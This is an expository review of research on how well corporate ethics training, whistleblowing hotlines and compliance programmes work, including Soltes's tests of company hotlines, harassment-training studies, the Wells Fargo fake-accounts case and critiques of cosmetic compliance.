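Part of the reason this training worked so much better than the phishing training is probably the behaviour each tried to change. Someone going through an inbox decides in seconds and may not be thinking about security. An officer facing a distressed man with a knife often has a few minutes, knows the situation is dangerous, and can use a technique he remembers. Officers also had more reason to pay attention, because an officer who handles such an encounter badly may get hurt, while most employees who click on a simulated link lose only a minute.

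### Harassment training and who receives it

Training on the same subject can have opposite effects depending on whom a company trains and how. Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, studied about 800 firms. They had no reliable count of harassment, so they used the number of women in management as a proxy. They reasoned that harassment causes women to quit, so a programme that reduces it should lead to more women managers over time, and one that backfires should lead to fewer.

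Firms had more women managers after they began training their managers to deal with harassment. These courses assume that managers want to help victims, and teach them how to step in. Training for all employees, which treats trainees as suspects, could backfire. Firms had fewer women managers after they introduced formal grievance procedures, and Dobbin and Kalev link this to surveys in which such procedures provoke retaliation.

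Programmes also worked better in firms with more women managers, since women are more likely than men to believe complaints and less likely to react badly to the training. But Dobbin and Kalev also argue that in these firms a programme can provoke a backlash against some groups of women.

The number of women managers is a fairly indirect measure of harassment, because it also depends on hiring, promotion and many other factors. Selection effects could also explain part of the pattern, for instance if firms set up grievance procedures because they already had a harassment problem. The study is therefore weaker causal evidence than the Louisville trial.

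Still, the results should worry anyone who gives companies credit for having harassment training. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that companies could protect themselves from certain harassment suits, and Dobbin and Kalev (2020) write that training and grievance procedures then seemed like good news for both employees and companies. A firm could therefore expect some legal benefit from a course that treats its staff as suspects, even if the course causes women to leave.

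### Which features matter

These studies differ in subject, trainees and methods, so comparing them can suggest but not prove which features of training matter.

Repetition does not seem to be the main factor. The advisers took one exam, and the difference in their conduct showed in the years that followed. The bank held one session. The hospital employees faced ten campaigns in eight months, and many of those who failed got a lesson, but the employees hardly improved. More frequent training may well help people keep a skill they have already learned, but it is unlikely to do much if they close the training page each time.

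Effort is a more plausible explanation. Advisers had to learn the material to get their licence, whereas hospital staff could ignore theirs. Active practice might also help because it requires effort, but none of these studies compared otherwise identical courses with and without practice.

Training seems to work better when it teaches people what to do in a given situation. Louisville's officers learned how to handle a particular kind of encounter, and managers in the firms Dobbin and Kalev studied learned how to intervene. The exam is a partial exception, because it covered general duties as well as specific rules and still reduced theft and fraud.

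Who receives the training may matter most. The exam's ethics content worked best on people with little experience and worst on those who had already broken the rules, so a company should expect more from training new staff than from training known offenders. Managers are also a promising group to train, because they can act on other people's conduct.

The effect of training also depends on the workplace people return to. The exam made little difference at firms where misconduct was widespread, much as codes did little in Kaptein's survey where managers ignored them. According to NCJA, an association of US criminal justice agencies, Engel's team recommend combining de-escalation training with oversight by supervisors. A completion rate measures almost none of this. Two companies could both truthfully report that 98% of employees had completed their training, even if one gave new staff a demanding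 exam and taught its managers to intervene while the other sent everyone a page that they closed after a few seconds.

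## Hotlines and other reporting channels

A hotline helps a company find out about misconduct that its codes and training did not prevent. It can be a phone number, a web page or an e-mail address, and staff can usually use it anonymously. Companies want such reports because employees often know about a fraud before the auditors do. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, cites a survey of fraud cases in which nearly 40% came to light through tips. Frauds that tips exposed had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those that external auditors found and 36 for those that law enforcement found. The tips may not explain the whole difference, because the frauds that colleagues notice may be the more obvious ones.

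### From seeing misconduct to seeing a result

Suppose a supervisor tells an accounts clerk to leave this month's invoices in a drawer until next quarter so the department stays within its budget. She suspects this is wrong. A hotline can help only if she knows about it, trusts it and gets through. Someone then has to answer her, investigate and correct the accounts. If she and her colleagues never see a result, they may not report the next problem.

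A company could measure something at every step.

| Step | Possible indicator | What the indicator leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| She sees misconduct | Share of staff who say in a survey that they saw some | Misconduct that nobody recognised |
| She knows of the line | Share of staff who can say how to reach it | Whether they would use it |
| She trusts it | Share of staff who expect fair treatment if they report | Whether they are right |
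| She gets through | Result of a test call or test report | Whether anyone acts on reports |
| Someone answers | Days until the first reply | Whether the reply is any good |
| Someone investigates | Share of reports that investigators confirm | How hard they looked |
| She sees a result | Share of reporters who learn the outcome and suffer no retaliation | Whether misconduct falls |

Outsiders usually have none of these figures. They can read about a company's hotline in its code of conduct, or read an AI developer's whistleblowing policy, but these documents are only evidence that the channel formally exists.

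Trust is probably the hardest step to measure. Employees may stay silent for moral reasons as well as from fear of retaliation, according to IZA World of Labor, an online publication on labour economics. Soltes cites a 2016 industry survey in which 58% of reports were anonymous, but this figure is an ambiguous measure of trust. Staff may withhold their names because they fear their managers, or they may be willing to report only because they trust the company not to trace them.

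*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) points out that penalties may matter to potential whistleblowers as well as to wrongdoers. A clerk who expects her supervisor to escape punishment has little reason to risk reporting misconduct.

Employees can also respond to misconduct without using the hotline. Kaptein (2009), in *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing*, asked working Americans whether they would do nothing, confront the wrongdoer, tell management, call the hotline or go outside the organisation. Those who rated many aspects of their organisation's ethical culture highly were more inclined to confront the wrongdoer, tell management or call the hotline, and less inclined to do nothing or go outside. The study measured intentions, but it shows why a hotline's call count is incomplete. If an employee talks a supervisor out of misconduct or tells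 the supervisor's manager, those responses do not appear in the count.

### Soltes tests the lines

Soltes drew a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized American companies from two stock indices. In 2017 he tested the hotlines he could find. He called the phone lines, asked whether he could make an anonymous report, and said he would ring back later. He also followed the web links. He then sent companies up to four inquiries, spread over two months in random order:

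- A city council member wants to use the company's car park for his child's school, and he could influence later zoning decisions that affect the company.
- Someone in the company is holding back invoices.
- A photograph shows a co-worker at a neo-Nazi rally, and the writer is afraid of working with this person.
- A manager assigns a client to staff who drink with that client, and the writer does not drink for religious reasons.

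Experienced compliance officers found his first inquiries too precise and well formatted to be realistic, so he made them more casual. He phrased each one as a request for guidance, because companies seldom tell someone who files a report how the investigation ended, but they must answer a question to be helpful. He sent the inquiries only through websites and by e-mail because, in his pilot, the people who took reports by phone wrote them down so differently that companies would not have received the same inquiry.

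Soltes found at least one obstacle to reporting at 49 companies, or 20% of the sample. He could not test another 19, mostly because the contact details were behind a company login. Of the 53 obstacles, 43 were on the web. The most common was a link to the general page of the contractor that ran the hotline, with no indication of where to report about the company in question. E-mails to four addresses bounced, and two phone lines were dead. At one company, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number. She then used caller ID to ring Soltes back and offer to take his report, which was supposed to be anonymous. Another company's address for anonymous reports accepted e-mail only from company accounts that identified the sender.

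Not all of these obstacles would have stopped a determined employee. Soltes also made a narrower list of faults that effectively prevent a report, which covers only 16 of the 53 obstacles, or at most 7% of the companies he tested. But this list leaves out 13 websites that he recorded as incomplete or not working, so 7% is probably too low. He thinks it plausible that companies set up good hotlines and then fail to maintain them.

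Once an inquiry got through, companies usually replied.

| Inquiry | Number sent | Closed or unanswered after two weeks | Average days to first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 |
| Invoices | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 |
| Rally | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 |
| Drinking | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 |

Soltes's draft gives the response rate as more than 90%, but 64 of the 638 inquiries were closed or unanswered, which puts the rate at almost exactly 90%. The published version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), reports that about 10% of firms did not respond in time.

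Nine in ten inquiries got an answer, so employers that never follow up on complaints can't be typical, though some may exist. One lawyer had claimed that many employers do this and set up hotlines merely to protect themselves from liability. But a fifth of these companies had at least one obstacle, so a listed hotline isn't necessarily a working one. The companies were also larger than most and probably had more compliance staff, so smaller ones may well do worse.

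The 90% response rate covers only inquiries that Soltes managed to send. Each one went to about 160 companies, rather than 250, because he needed a website or e-mail address that would accept it. The rate therefore excludes companies that had only a phone line, and it doesn't measure the chance that an employee who sets out to report something will get an answer.

### A prompt answer is not an investigation

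Most companies asked for more information before giving advice. On the car park, 46 companies gave a definite answer without asking anything, and 52% of them approved while 47% did not. One company thought that lending the car park would make it a good neighbour. Another thought it might be an improper payment, which its bribery and lobbying policies prohibited. On the invoices, one company called the practice a form of financial fraud, and another called it ordinary cash-flow management as long as the accounts recorded the amounts owed. Two companies referred the writer to human resources, which counts as a reply just as much as any of the other responses.

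Soltes left the invoice inquiry vague on purpose, so companies could reasonably disagree about it. The study can't show which of them would have examined the accounts, because he sent no follow-up information and there was no real misconduct to find. It also doesn't show whether a company would have protected an employee who gave her name.

A hotline can receive calls for years without anyone investigating them properly, as happened at ADT, an American home security company. Its forensic audit manager wrote that the hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, but that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the actionable ones. In one case, the company received more than seven calls over two years about a scheme to misappropriate assets that cost it over $100,000. He estimated that investigating the first call properly might have limited the loss to $7,000.

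### Which companies had the worse hotlines?

Soltes's study also gives some evidence on whether a hotline's features are related to the rest of the company. In their codes of conduct, 33 companies (13%) discouraged anonymous reports, for example by warning that these may be impossible to investigate thoroughly. Companies were more likely to do this if they had characteristics that usually go with weak financial controls, or if they had a larger number of recent violations. The estimated probability rose from 10% for a company with one violation to 17% for a company with three.

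This looks like a warning sign that an outsider could find by reading the code. But the wording may have an innocent explanation, because investigators can question a named employee more easily. The violations also came first, so a company might have changed its wording after a scandal. The study does not test whether the wording predicts later scandals.

Companies with characteristics that go with weak controls were, by contrast, less likely to have obstacles, and also less likely to leave the two financial inquiries unanswered. Soltes suggests that companies with good controls may get fewer calls and so fail to notice that the line is broken. A rater who marked companies down for discouraging anonymity would therefore tend to penalise different companies from a rater who marked them down for dead links. Companies with a recent criminal violation had more obstacles, but the evidence was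 weak, and only about ten companies in the sample had such a violation.

Nobody has yet shown that companies that fail a live test of their hotline go on to commit more misconduct.

### How investigators treat anonymous reports

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies to accept anonymous reports about accounting, but these reports are of little use if the people who receive them don't take them seriously. The study that seemed to show most clearly that recipients discount anonymous reports is no longer usable as evidence. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described an experiment with 83 experienced members of audit committees, the board committees that oversee financial reporting. Each member judged an allegation that executives had manipulated the accounts. The experiment varied whether the report was anonymous and how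 much it threatened the member's own reputation. Hunton and Rose claimed that members found anonymous and reputation-threatening allegations less credible and devoted fewer resources to investigating them.

The journal retracted the article in 2015. Hunton had produced the data and, when asked, gave no evidence that they were valid. An investigation by Bentley University, his former employer, found compelling evidence that he had fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) reports that Rose himself requested the retraction. The claim may still be true, but the experiment gives no reason to believe it. Readers can easily miss the retraction because the University of New Hampshire's press release, *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds*, carries no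 notice of it.

Rose also worked on a similar experiment without Hunton. Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, gave reports of accounting misconduct to the heads of companies' internal audit departments and their deputies. These auditors, too, found anonymous reports significantly less credible. They also gave less credence to allegations that someone had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, but put more resources into investigating them, perhaps because they seemed too serious to ignore.

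One problem with an anonymous report is that the investigator can't ask questions. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* describes an online experiment that compared one-way reports with exchanges between investigator and whistleblower. Investigators found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones when communication was one-way, but the difference was not statistically significant when it was two-way. They also allocated similar amounts to investigating anonymous and named reports.

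A company can make such exchanges possible by giving the anonymous reporter a PIN and a password for logging back in. Four companies in Soltes's sample used answering machines or answering services instead, so they could not question callers who wanted to stay anonymous. Outsiders can check whether a hotline has this feature, and some experimental evidence suggests that it matters.

### More reports and fewer lawsuits

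In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were lower. A high number of hotline reports can make a company look worse than its peers, but these findings suggest that this impression is usually misleading.

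The best-known figures come from a 2018 version. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that firms whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 9.1% less in total settlements. (A standard deviation measures how far firms typically are from the average.) The researchers' own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, puts these differences at 3.9% and 8.9%, and at 6.9% and 20.4% over three years. The researchers measured hotline use by the number of reports per employee, how much detail employees provided and how often managers opened the files.

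Stubben and Welch argue that all firms have problems and that the number of reports reflects how many of those problems management hears about. Firms with many reports later faced fewer lawsuits, whereas they should have faced more if a high count mainly meant more misconduct. This is a good argument against treating a high count as bad news in itself, and it is stronger because the reports came before the lawsuits.

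The study doesn't show that the hotlines prevented anything. Every firm in the data had one, so the study compares heavy use with light use and can't estimate the effect of setting one up. Managers who treat people decently may receive more reports because staff trust them, and face fewer lawsuits because there is less to sue over. Firms with weaker corporate governance used their hotlines less, as did firms whose accounts relied more on managers' discretionary estimates, which can be a sign of manipulated earnings. Both findings fit this explanation, but they also fit the idea that hotlines help keep managers honest.

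Lawsuits are also an imperfect outcome measure. A company that hears about harassment early may avoid a lawsuit by stopping the harassment or by paying the victim to leave quietly, so fewer lawsuits don't necessarily mean less harassment.

The association is too small to be much help to an investor judging a single company. If a firm would otherwise have 25 lawsuits pending, 3.8% fewer means 24, and chance alone often moves a count of that size by about five. A regulator looking at thousands of firms might still find the association useful.

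All of the reports came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems and so has a commercial interest in this result. The researchers approached the company and received no payment, according to NAVEX Global's *Independent Ground-Breaking Research Shows Strong Return on Investment for Whistleblower Hotline Use* (2018). The company paid for a white paper about the study, as the white paper's writer disclosed in Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail* (2018).

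NAVEX Global's white paper *Strength in Numbers* (2018) goes further than the evidence. It concedes that well-run companies may simply encourage reporting, but it also concludes that more reporting is "always better" and suggests that companies might encourage it through performance reviews. If managers rewarded staff for filing reports, the count would rise even if staff trusted the hotline no more than before, and it would stop being informative.

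### When nobody calls

When 21st Century Fox was accused of ignoring a television host's inappropriate conduct, it replied that no employee had ever reported misconduct on its anonymous hotline. People familiar with the company's practices said nobody there talked about having a hotline. The company then said the hotline had existed for more than a decade, but that the company had only recently begun to "highlight" it to employees. The lack of reports was therefore little evidence of good conduct.

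Few or no hotline reports can reflect good conduct, ignorance of the hotline or distrust of it. In a small company, a year without reports can also be chance. By 2016, firms in NAVEX Global's data received about 16 reports a year per 1,000 employees. If reports arrived independently at that rate, a company with 50 employees would get none in nearly half of all years. Even at the computer industry's lower rate of about 5.6 per 1,000, a company with 1,000 employees would get none only about once in 250 years. Reports aren't fully independent, since one incident can prompt several, but chance is still unlikely to explain why a large company received none.

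Exceptionally good conduct is seldom the reason a hotline receives few or no reports. Most reports concern everyday workplace matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only about 2% concern accounting. It would be very unusual for a company of 10,000 people to go a year without anyone having a complaint about a colleague or manager.

Industry benchmarks are of limited help with such cases. NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) covers 2.15 million reports from over 4,000 organisations, but it excludes organisations that received fewer than ten, so a company with none cannot use it to compare itself with similar companies. Comparisons across industries can also mislead, because utilities had about 26 reports per 1,000 employees in the earlier data, nearly five times the rate at computer firms.

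Other measures can help to separate the explanations.

| Measure | Little misconduct | Staff don't know of the line | Staff don't trust the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can say how to reach it | Most | Few | Most |
| Staff who saw misconduct in the past year | Few | Many | Many |
| Staff who expect retaliation for reporting | Few | Could be few or many | Many |
| Reports to regulators, courts or the press | Few | Probably some | Probably some |

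An anonymous survey covers the first three rows, and it should also ask people what they did about the misconduct they saw. Suppose 200 of a company's 2,000 employees saw misconduct and nobody called the hotline. The hotline's records would be the same whether 150 of them told a manager who dealt with it or told nobody because they feared for their jobs. The company has little to worry about in the first case, but the silence is a serious problem in the second.

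The substantiation rate, which is the share of reports that investigators confirm, can help interpret low and high report counts, but not a count of zero, because there is nothing to confirm. A higher rate isn't always better. If one company confirms 8 of 10 reports and another confirms 40 of 100, the first has twice the rate, perhaps because its staff call only when they have proof, but the second has learned of five times as many real problems. A low rate may mean that staff report petty complaints or that, as at ADT, nobody investigates reports properly. The mix of reports also matters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019) argues that employees who pass on what someone else saw are less likely to be serving their own interests, though a witness presumably knows more about the event.

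Dobbin and Kalev's work on harassment suggests that formal grievance procedures can provoke retaliation. Retaliation is difficult to count because an employee who has suffered it once may not risk another complaint. Instead of relying on complaints, a company could track whether employees who reported under their own names leave, or miss out on promotion, more often than similar colleagues. It can't do this for anonymous reporters without identifying them.

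The share of reports that go outside the company is a useful measure of its internal channels because most external whistleblowers try an internal channel first, according to research that Kaptein cites. If an employee goes to a regulator after her company ignored her, the internal channel has failed at least once. But regulators may keep such reports confidential, so neither the company nor an outsider can be sure of seeing them all. It is also unclear how much hotline use reduces external reporting. NAVEX Global claims in a white paper that companies with more internal reports had fewer external ones, but Stubben and Welch report no association between the two in their own summary.

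## Whole ethics programmes, and why formal rules and daily practice diverge

Codes, training and hotlines depend on one another. A hotline is of little use if employees have never learned what counts as a bribe, or if managers never discipline anyone who is reported. A complete programme might therefore predict conduct better than any single part.

Kaptein tested this in a 2015 study of 5,065 employees of US companies, dividing ethics programmes into nine components. Unethical behaviour was less frequent in organisations with a programme, and employees observed less of it the more components the programme had. Accountability policies had the strongest relationship with misconduct, which fits the finding of Kish-Gephart and colleagues that enforcing a code matters more than having one. Pre-employment screening had no relationship with misconduct, although under the US sentencing guidelines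 companies are expected to keep known rule-breakers out of positions of discretion.

Kaptein also recommends that companies start with a code, then add training, accountability policies, monitoring, and procedures for investigating and correcting misconduct. An ethics office, a report line and incentives come later, and these were related to misconduct only indirectly. But a survey of employees doesn't follow companies as they adopt the components in different orders, so it is better evidence for which components matter than for their order.

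This result appeals to raters because outsiders can often count a programme's components. But managers who take ethics seriously probably build more components, so the result may partly reflect a selection effect.

### When employees grade both the programme and its results

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US membership body for people who run such programmes, surveyed 5,101 American employees in late 2017. It sorted their employers by the programme that employees described. A minimum programme met the sentencing guidelines, a moderate one added fewer than 30% of a list of further objectives, and a high-quality one added more than half. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Measuring the Impact of Ethics & Compliance Programs* (2018) gives these results:

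| Programme | Reported misconduct | Satisfied with the response | Strong or fairly strong ethical culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 20% | 13% |
| Minimum | 79% | 74% | 58% |
| Moderate | 91% | 93% | 68% |
| High quality | 93% | 94% | 73% |

The gap between no programme and a minimum one is very large, and a code, a training course and a hotline are unlikely to have produced all of it. As in Kaptein's survey on codes, the same employees described both the programme and its results. The measures also overlap. For example, one of the further objectives is that investigations are fair to everyone involved, and believing that they are is nearly the same as being satisfied with how the company handles reports.

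Beyond the minimum, the differences shrink. The step from 91% to 93% may be chance, since the sampling error was 1.4 percentage points for the whole survey and is larger for each group. The comparisons concern reporting, satisfaction and culture, and an employer could do well on all three without having less fraud. The Initiative also has a stake in the results, because it offers certification and promotes high-quality programmes. More generally, Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* warns that vendors conduct or commission much of the survey research on what makes programmes effective.

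### Programmes and recorded violations

McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) compared companies' ethics programmes with their recorded violations of federal workplace-safety rules over time, rather than relying on employees' opinions. They measured every element in the sentencing guidelines except whether a company had appointed a particular person to run the programme. They found that the programmes had no effect on violations overall, and their one robust finding was that companies with more of the recommended elements had more wilful and repeat violations. The law professor Krawiec relies heavily on these results in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the fullest published criticism of such programmes.

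McKendall and her co-authors speculated that some companies use programmes to hide managers' involvement or reduce the company's liability, because managers are more likely to know about wilful and repeat violations than about other kinds. There are other possible explanations that are more innocent. The violations may have come before the programme, or dangerous work may account for both. An ethics programme designed mainly to prevent fraud and bribery may also do little about unguarded machines. Of the other factors the researchers took into account, only financial performance mattered, with more violations at companies whose profits were falling.

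Krawiec found only three large studies that systematically tested the guidelines' assumptions, and none of them found that the recommended measures deter crime. One was Mathews's study of codes and civil actions. Mathews was also surprised to find that companies had more violations if their codes required employees to sign statements of compliance or mentioned maintaining the company's reputation. She suggested that executives of law-abiding companies may not feel they need to convince anyone of their good name. An outsider could look for these features in a published code, but Mathews had not predicted this result, and a researcher who compares many features with violations will find some correlations by chance.

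In Kaptein's survey, employees reported seeing less misconduct where ethics programmes had more components, while the studies of safety records found no such benefit. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because employees' answers are subjective and safety violations are only a small part of what a programme is supposed to prevent. But safety records are closer to what a regulator wants to predict, and the studies that use them give little support for judging a programme by how many components it has.

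### What employees think the programme is for

Two companies can have the same policies, training and hotlines, but their employees may differ in why they think these exist. In *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, Treviño and colleagues (1999) surveyed employees at six large American companies and found that programmes worked best where employees saw them as part of a culture based on shared values. The important factors were leaders who cared about ethics, fair treatment of employees, rewards for ethical conduct, concern for people outside the company, and consistency between policies and actions.

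Treviño and colleagues found that two things did the most harm: a belief among employees that the programme existed only to protect top management from blame, and a culture of self-interest and unquestioning obedience. They linked effective programmes to less unethical or illegal behaviour, more requests for advice and more willingness to bring bad news to management.

Employees judge the purpose of an ethics programme by what the company does, such as whether it dismissed a junior clerk for something a vice-president did openly. The company's stated purpose is no guide to what they believe. Any company can write that its programme is based on values, and one that wants to protect its executives has more reason than most to do so.

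Programmes that employees see as being about rules also have some value. Weaver and Treviño (1999), in *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, surveyed employees at a large financial services company. Seeing the programme as oriented towards values was associated with seven outcomes, and seeing it as oriented towards compliance was associated with four. As in the other employee surveys, the misconduct that employees saw may have shaped their opinion of the programme.

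### Formal systems under pressure

Employees also learn what to do from targets, colleagues and who gets promoted. Smith-Crowe, Tenbrunsel and colleagues (2015), in *The Ethics “Fix”*, studied how these informal influences combine with formal systems such as training and advice lines. They measured deception, a central part of fraud. Stronger formal systems were associated with less deception where employees felt a strong informal push to do wrong, but made little difference elsewhere. The study covered 974 employees of for-profit organisations, according to Ethical Systems' summary of the same name.

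This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. It causes serious trouble for anyone reading a checklist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these shares of salespeople deceive customers:

| | Weak formal system | Strong formal system |
|---|---|---|
| Little pressure to do wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Strong pressure to do wrong | 30% | 18% |

A strong formal system is well worth having in a company with strong pressure. But a rater who sees only the checklist would rank a company with a strong system and strong pressure above one with a weak system and little pressure, even though 18% of salespeople deceive customers in the first and only 5% in the second.

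Comparing many companies can even make helpful formal systems look harmful. Say there are 100 companies with strong pressure, of which 80 have strong formal systems because they have had scandals, and 100 with little pressure, of which 20 have strong systems. The average rate of deception is then 15.4% at companies with strong systems and 10% at companies with weak ones, even though the systems reduced deception under pressure and did not increase it elsewhere. Something similar could explain why companies with more complete programmes had more wilful safety violations.

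Results also depend on which companies researchers study. Formal systems would show a large benefit in a study of high-pressure sales teams but almost none in a study of mostly calm workplaces. Smith-Crowe and Tenbrunsel's team think the interaction helps explain why research on formal systems has had mixed results.

Their finding is hard to reconcile with Kaptein's earlier survey on codes, in which no feature of a code was significantly related to misconduct where employees rated their managers lowest. Pressure to do wrong would presumably be strong in those workplaces. Perhaps a code needs managers to apply it, whereas employees can use an advice line without going through them. The two studies also measured different things, and a formal system can't reduce deception much where there is little of it. The interaction needs more testing before anyone relies on its exact form, but leaving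 pressure off the checklist is still a problem if pressure affects conduct.

Ethical Systems concludes that a company should diagnose its culture before designing an ethics programme, since formal systems may waste money where the culture is already sound. This is sensible advice about spending, but pressure on employees can change quickly. A company that sets relaxed targets in a good year may set harsh ones in a bad year, and by then it may be too late to build a reporting channel that people trust.

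### How decoupling happens

A lasting gap between formal rules and daily practice can arise without anyone planning a sham. Suppose a manufacturer wants to satisfy prosecutors and large customers. They can see its code of conduct, training records and hotline, so it invests in those, but they can't see what a regional manager says to a salesman who missed his target because he refused to pay a bribe. The company is under less outside pressure to change that conversation, and changing it would reduce sales, so bonuses and promotions continue to depend on revenue.

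Staff then receive two conflicting instructions. They are taught every year that bribes are forbidden, but they see a colleague promoted whom everyone suspects of paying them. After a year or two they know which instruction counts. The people who wrote the code may be sincere but have no say over pay.

According to Ethical Systems, US prosecutors in a 2010 case under the law against bribing foreign officials accused the telecommunications company Alcatel-Lucent of failing to give staff appropriate incentives to follow its compliance programme.

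Legal advice can also change a programme's content. At a meeting on fair hiring and promotion at Lucky Stores, a supermarket company, a consultant asked managers for examples of stereotypes. A court later admitted the stereotypes they voiced about women as evidence in a discrimination case against the company. Krawiec describes how lawyers then advised companies to avoid discussing stereotypes in training, to write the materials with future litigation in mind and to make the sessions "jury worthy". Such training is probably safer for a company in court, but it may leave out the conversation most likely to change how managers treat women.

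Companies also have a financial reason to adopt formal rules without changing daily practice, since printing a code is much cheaper than giving up a profitable customer. Krawiec cites a survey of large American companies by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, who found that the vast majority had chosen the cheaper and possibly more symbolic kinds of ethics activity.

Academic studies of how programmes fail are rare. Ethical Systems singles out MacLean and Behnam's *The Dangers of Decoupling* (2010), a case study that relates compliance programmes to perceptions of legitimacy and to misconduct that has become part of normal work. A programme that impresses outsiders may make them less inclined to look closely, which could give misconduct more time to become routine. Employees who think the programme is only for show may also stop using the channels that could have exposed the misconduct. A single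 case can show that this process is possible, but not how common it is.

### The fake accounts at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo is the best-known example of incentives overpowering rules. *Good People, Bad Systems*, from the University of Arkansas's Walton College of business, explains that employees opened millions of fake accounts because their pay and job security depended on meeting sales quotas. They did not need training to know that it is wrong to open an account without a customer's request.

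A banker who ends the week three accounts short of her quota can be certain that her manager will notice, but if she invents three accounts, she may get away with it for months, or forever. Even severe penalties in a code have little force when they are unlikely and the trouble over a missed quota is certain and immediate. Each week that she and others cheat, their honest colleagues also look worse, so the pressure on them rises.

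Even a working hotline may not break this pattern. Suppose a colleague reports the banker, and an investigator confirms the fake accounts within a week and has her dismissed. The hotline has worked as designed, and the case will improve the bank's statistics on response times and substantiated reports, but her replacement starts with the same quota. A hotline can stop this kind of misconduct only if somebody reviews the cases together, sees that they share a cause and has the power to lower the quota. An outsider would learn more from finding out whether reports about quotas had ever led the bank to change one than from the number of calls.

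Fortune magazine ranked Wells Fargo 25th among the world's most admired companies in 2016, the year the scandal over unauthorised accounts broke, and then dropped it from the list. In the Harris survey of corporate reputations, the bank's score fell further in a single year than any other company's had. Outsiders changed their opinion after the accounts came to light, too late to warn customers.

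Sales quotas alone are a poor predictor of a scandal like Wells Fargo's, because plenty of companies pay staff for sales without ending up with millions of fake accounts. The World Management Survey, which economists use to measure how well companies are run, even treats target setting and incentives as practices likely to improve performance. *The Close Relationship* (Thompson, Sull and Kang, 2020) points out that the report by Wells Fargo's directors highlighted these same practices. The scandal does look predictable in hindsight, and Treviño and den Nieuwenboer have described it as a predictable result of the pressures and incentives at the bank, according to Ethical Systems' *How to Make Lying at Your Company Normal*.

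A rater would need to know how hard the targets were to meet honestly and what happened to people who missed them. If 60% of branches met a quota only in weeks when they opened many accounts that customers later closed unused, that would be a much more specific warning than any statement in the code of conduct. Companies hold data on both but rarely publish it.

### Cosmetic compliance and the courts

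The law can also reward companies for programmes that look good without changing conduct, which Krawiec calls "cosmetic compliance". She argues that companies can easily copy the visible features of an effective programme, while courts and regulators struggle to judge whether one works, especially after an offence. If they reduce liability for companies that have programmes, a company that profits from breaking the law can set up an inexpensive one, limit its liability and carry on. The law then deters less misconduct than it would without the reduction.

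Krawiec argues that honest companies lose too. Some employee of a large company will eventually break the law whatever its managers do, so the company needs the standard programme to avoid harsh treatment, even if its culture and incentives already work well. She accepts that most managers are probably sincere, but objects to a rule that treats sincere and insincere companies alike if they have the same documents.

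Her clearest examples come from harassment law. In 1998 the US Supreme Court created a defence for employers in some cases of harassment by supervisors. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. The Court did not require a written policy in every case, and it never held that having one was enough.

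Some lower courts went further. In a 2002 case against a Tennessee state agency, an appeals court accepted the defence because the agency had a policy, a complaint procedure that the employee had not used and a two-hour training session. In another case, an employee of the supermarket chain Publix had complained informally to three managers about harassment. The court still ruled that the company could not be treated as knowing about it, because she had not used the channels in its well-publicised policy. The formal channel thus made it easier for the company to disregard what its managers had heard.

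The sociologist Lauren Edelman made a similar criticism of employment law. She argued that judges came to accept the structures employers had built as evidence that the employers complied with the law. If she is right, a company's documents can predict the outcome of a lawsuit well even if they are a poor predictor of how much harassment occurs, so lawsuits would be a poor way to check whether the documents work. Krawiec's cases show that courts sometimes accept such structures as evidence of compliance, but she acknowledges that how much the structures reduce liability overall is only partly known.

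One response is to give companies no credit for their programmes. The Justice Department's antitrust division long did this, reasoning that the benefit of a programme should be the crimes it prevents. Stucke's *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* (2014) describes the inconsistency that resulted. The tyre maker Bridgestone had fixed prices for more than eight years and bribed foreign officials. Its compliance efforts were deficient in both areas, but the department required it to improve only its anti-bribery programme. Britain, France and Canada could reduce an antitrust fine because of a company's compliance efforts, but the European Union did not.

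Refusing to give companies credit for their ethics programmes removes the reward for a sham programme. It also treats a company that seriously tried and failed like one that never tried, which seems unfair and may discourage some companies from trying. The case for credit would be much stronger if courts could reliably tell these companies apart.

### Can a paper programme become real?

Defenders of flexible rules reply that a formal structure can influence conduct even if the people who set it up had other motives. A compliance officer hired purely to impress prosecutors still has a salary, a budget and a professional reputation to protect. An accountant told to falsify an invoice can point to the code, which is easier than telling his boss that the order is immoral. Once an employee files a written report, managers can't so easily claim later that they knew nothing. In the study of 974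 employees, formal systems mattered most where informal pressure favoured wrongdoing, which fits this reply.

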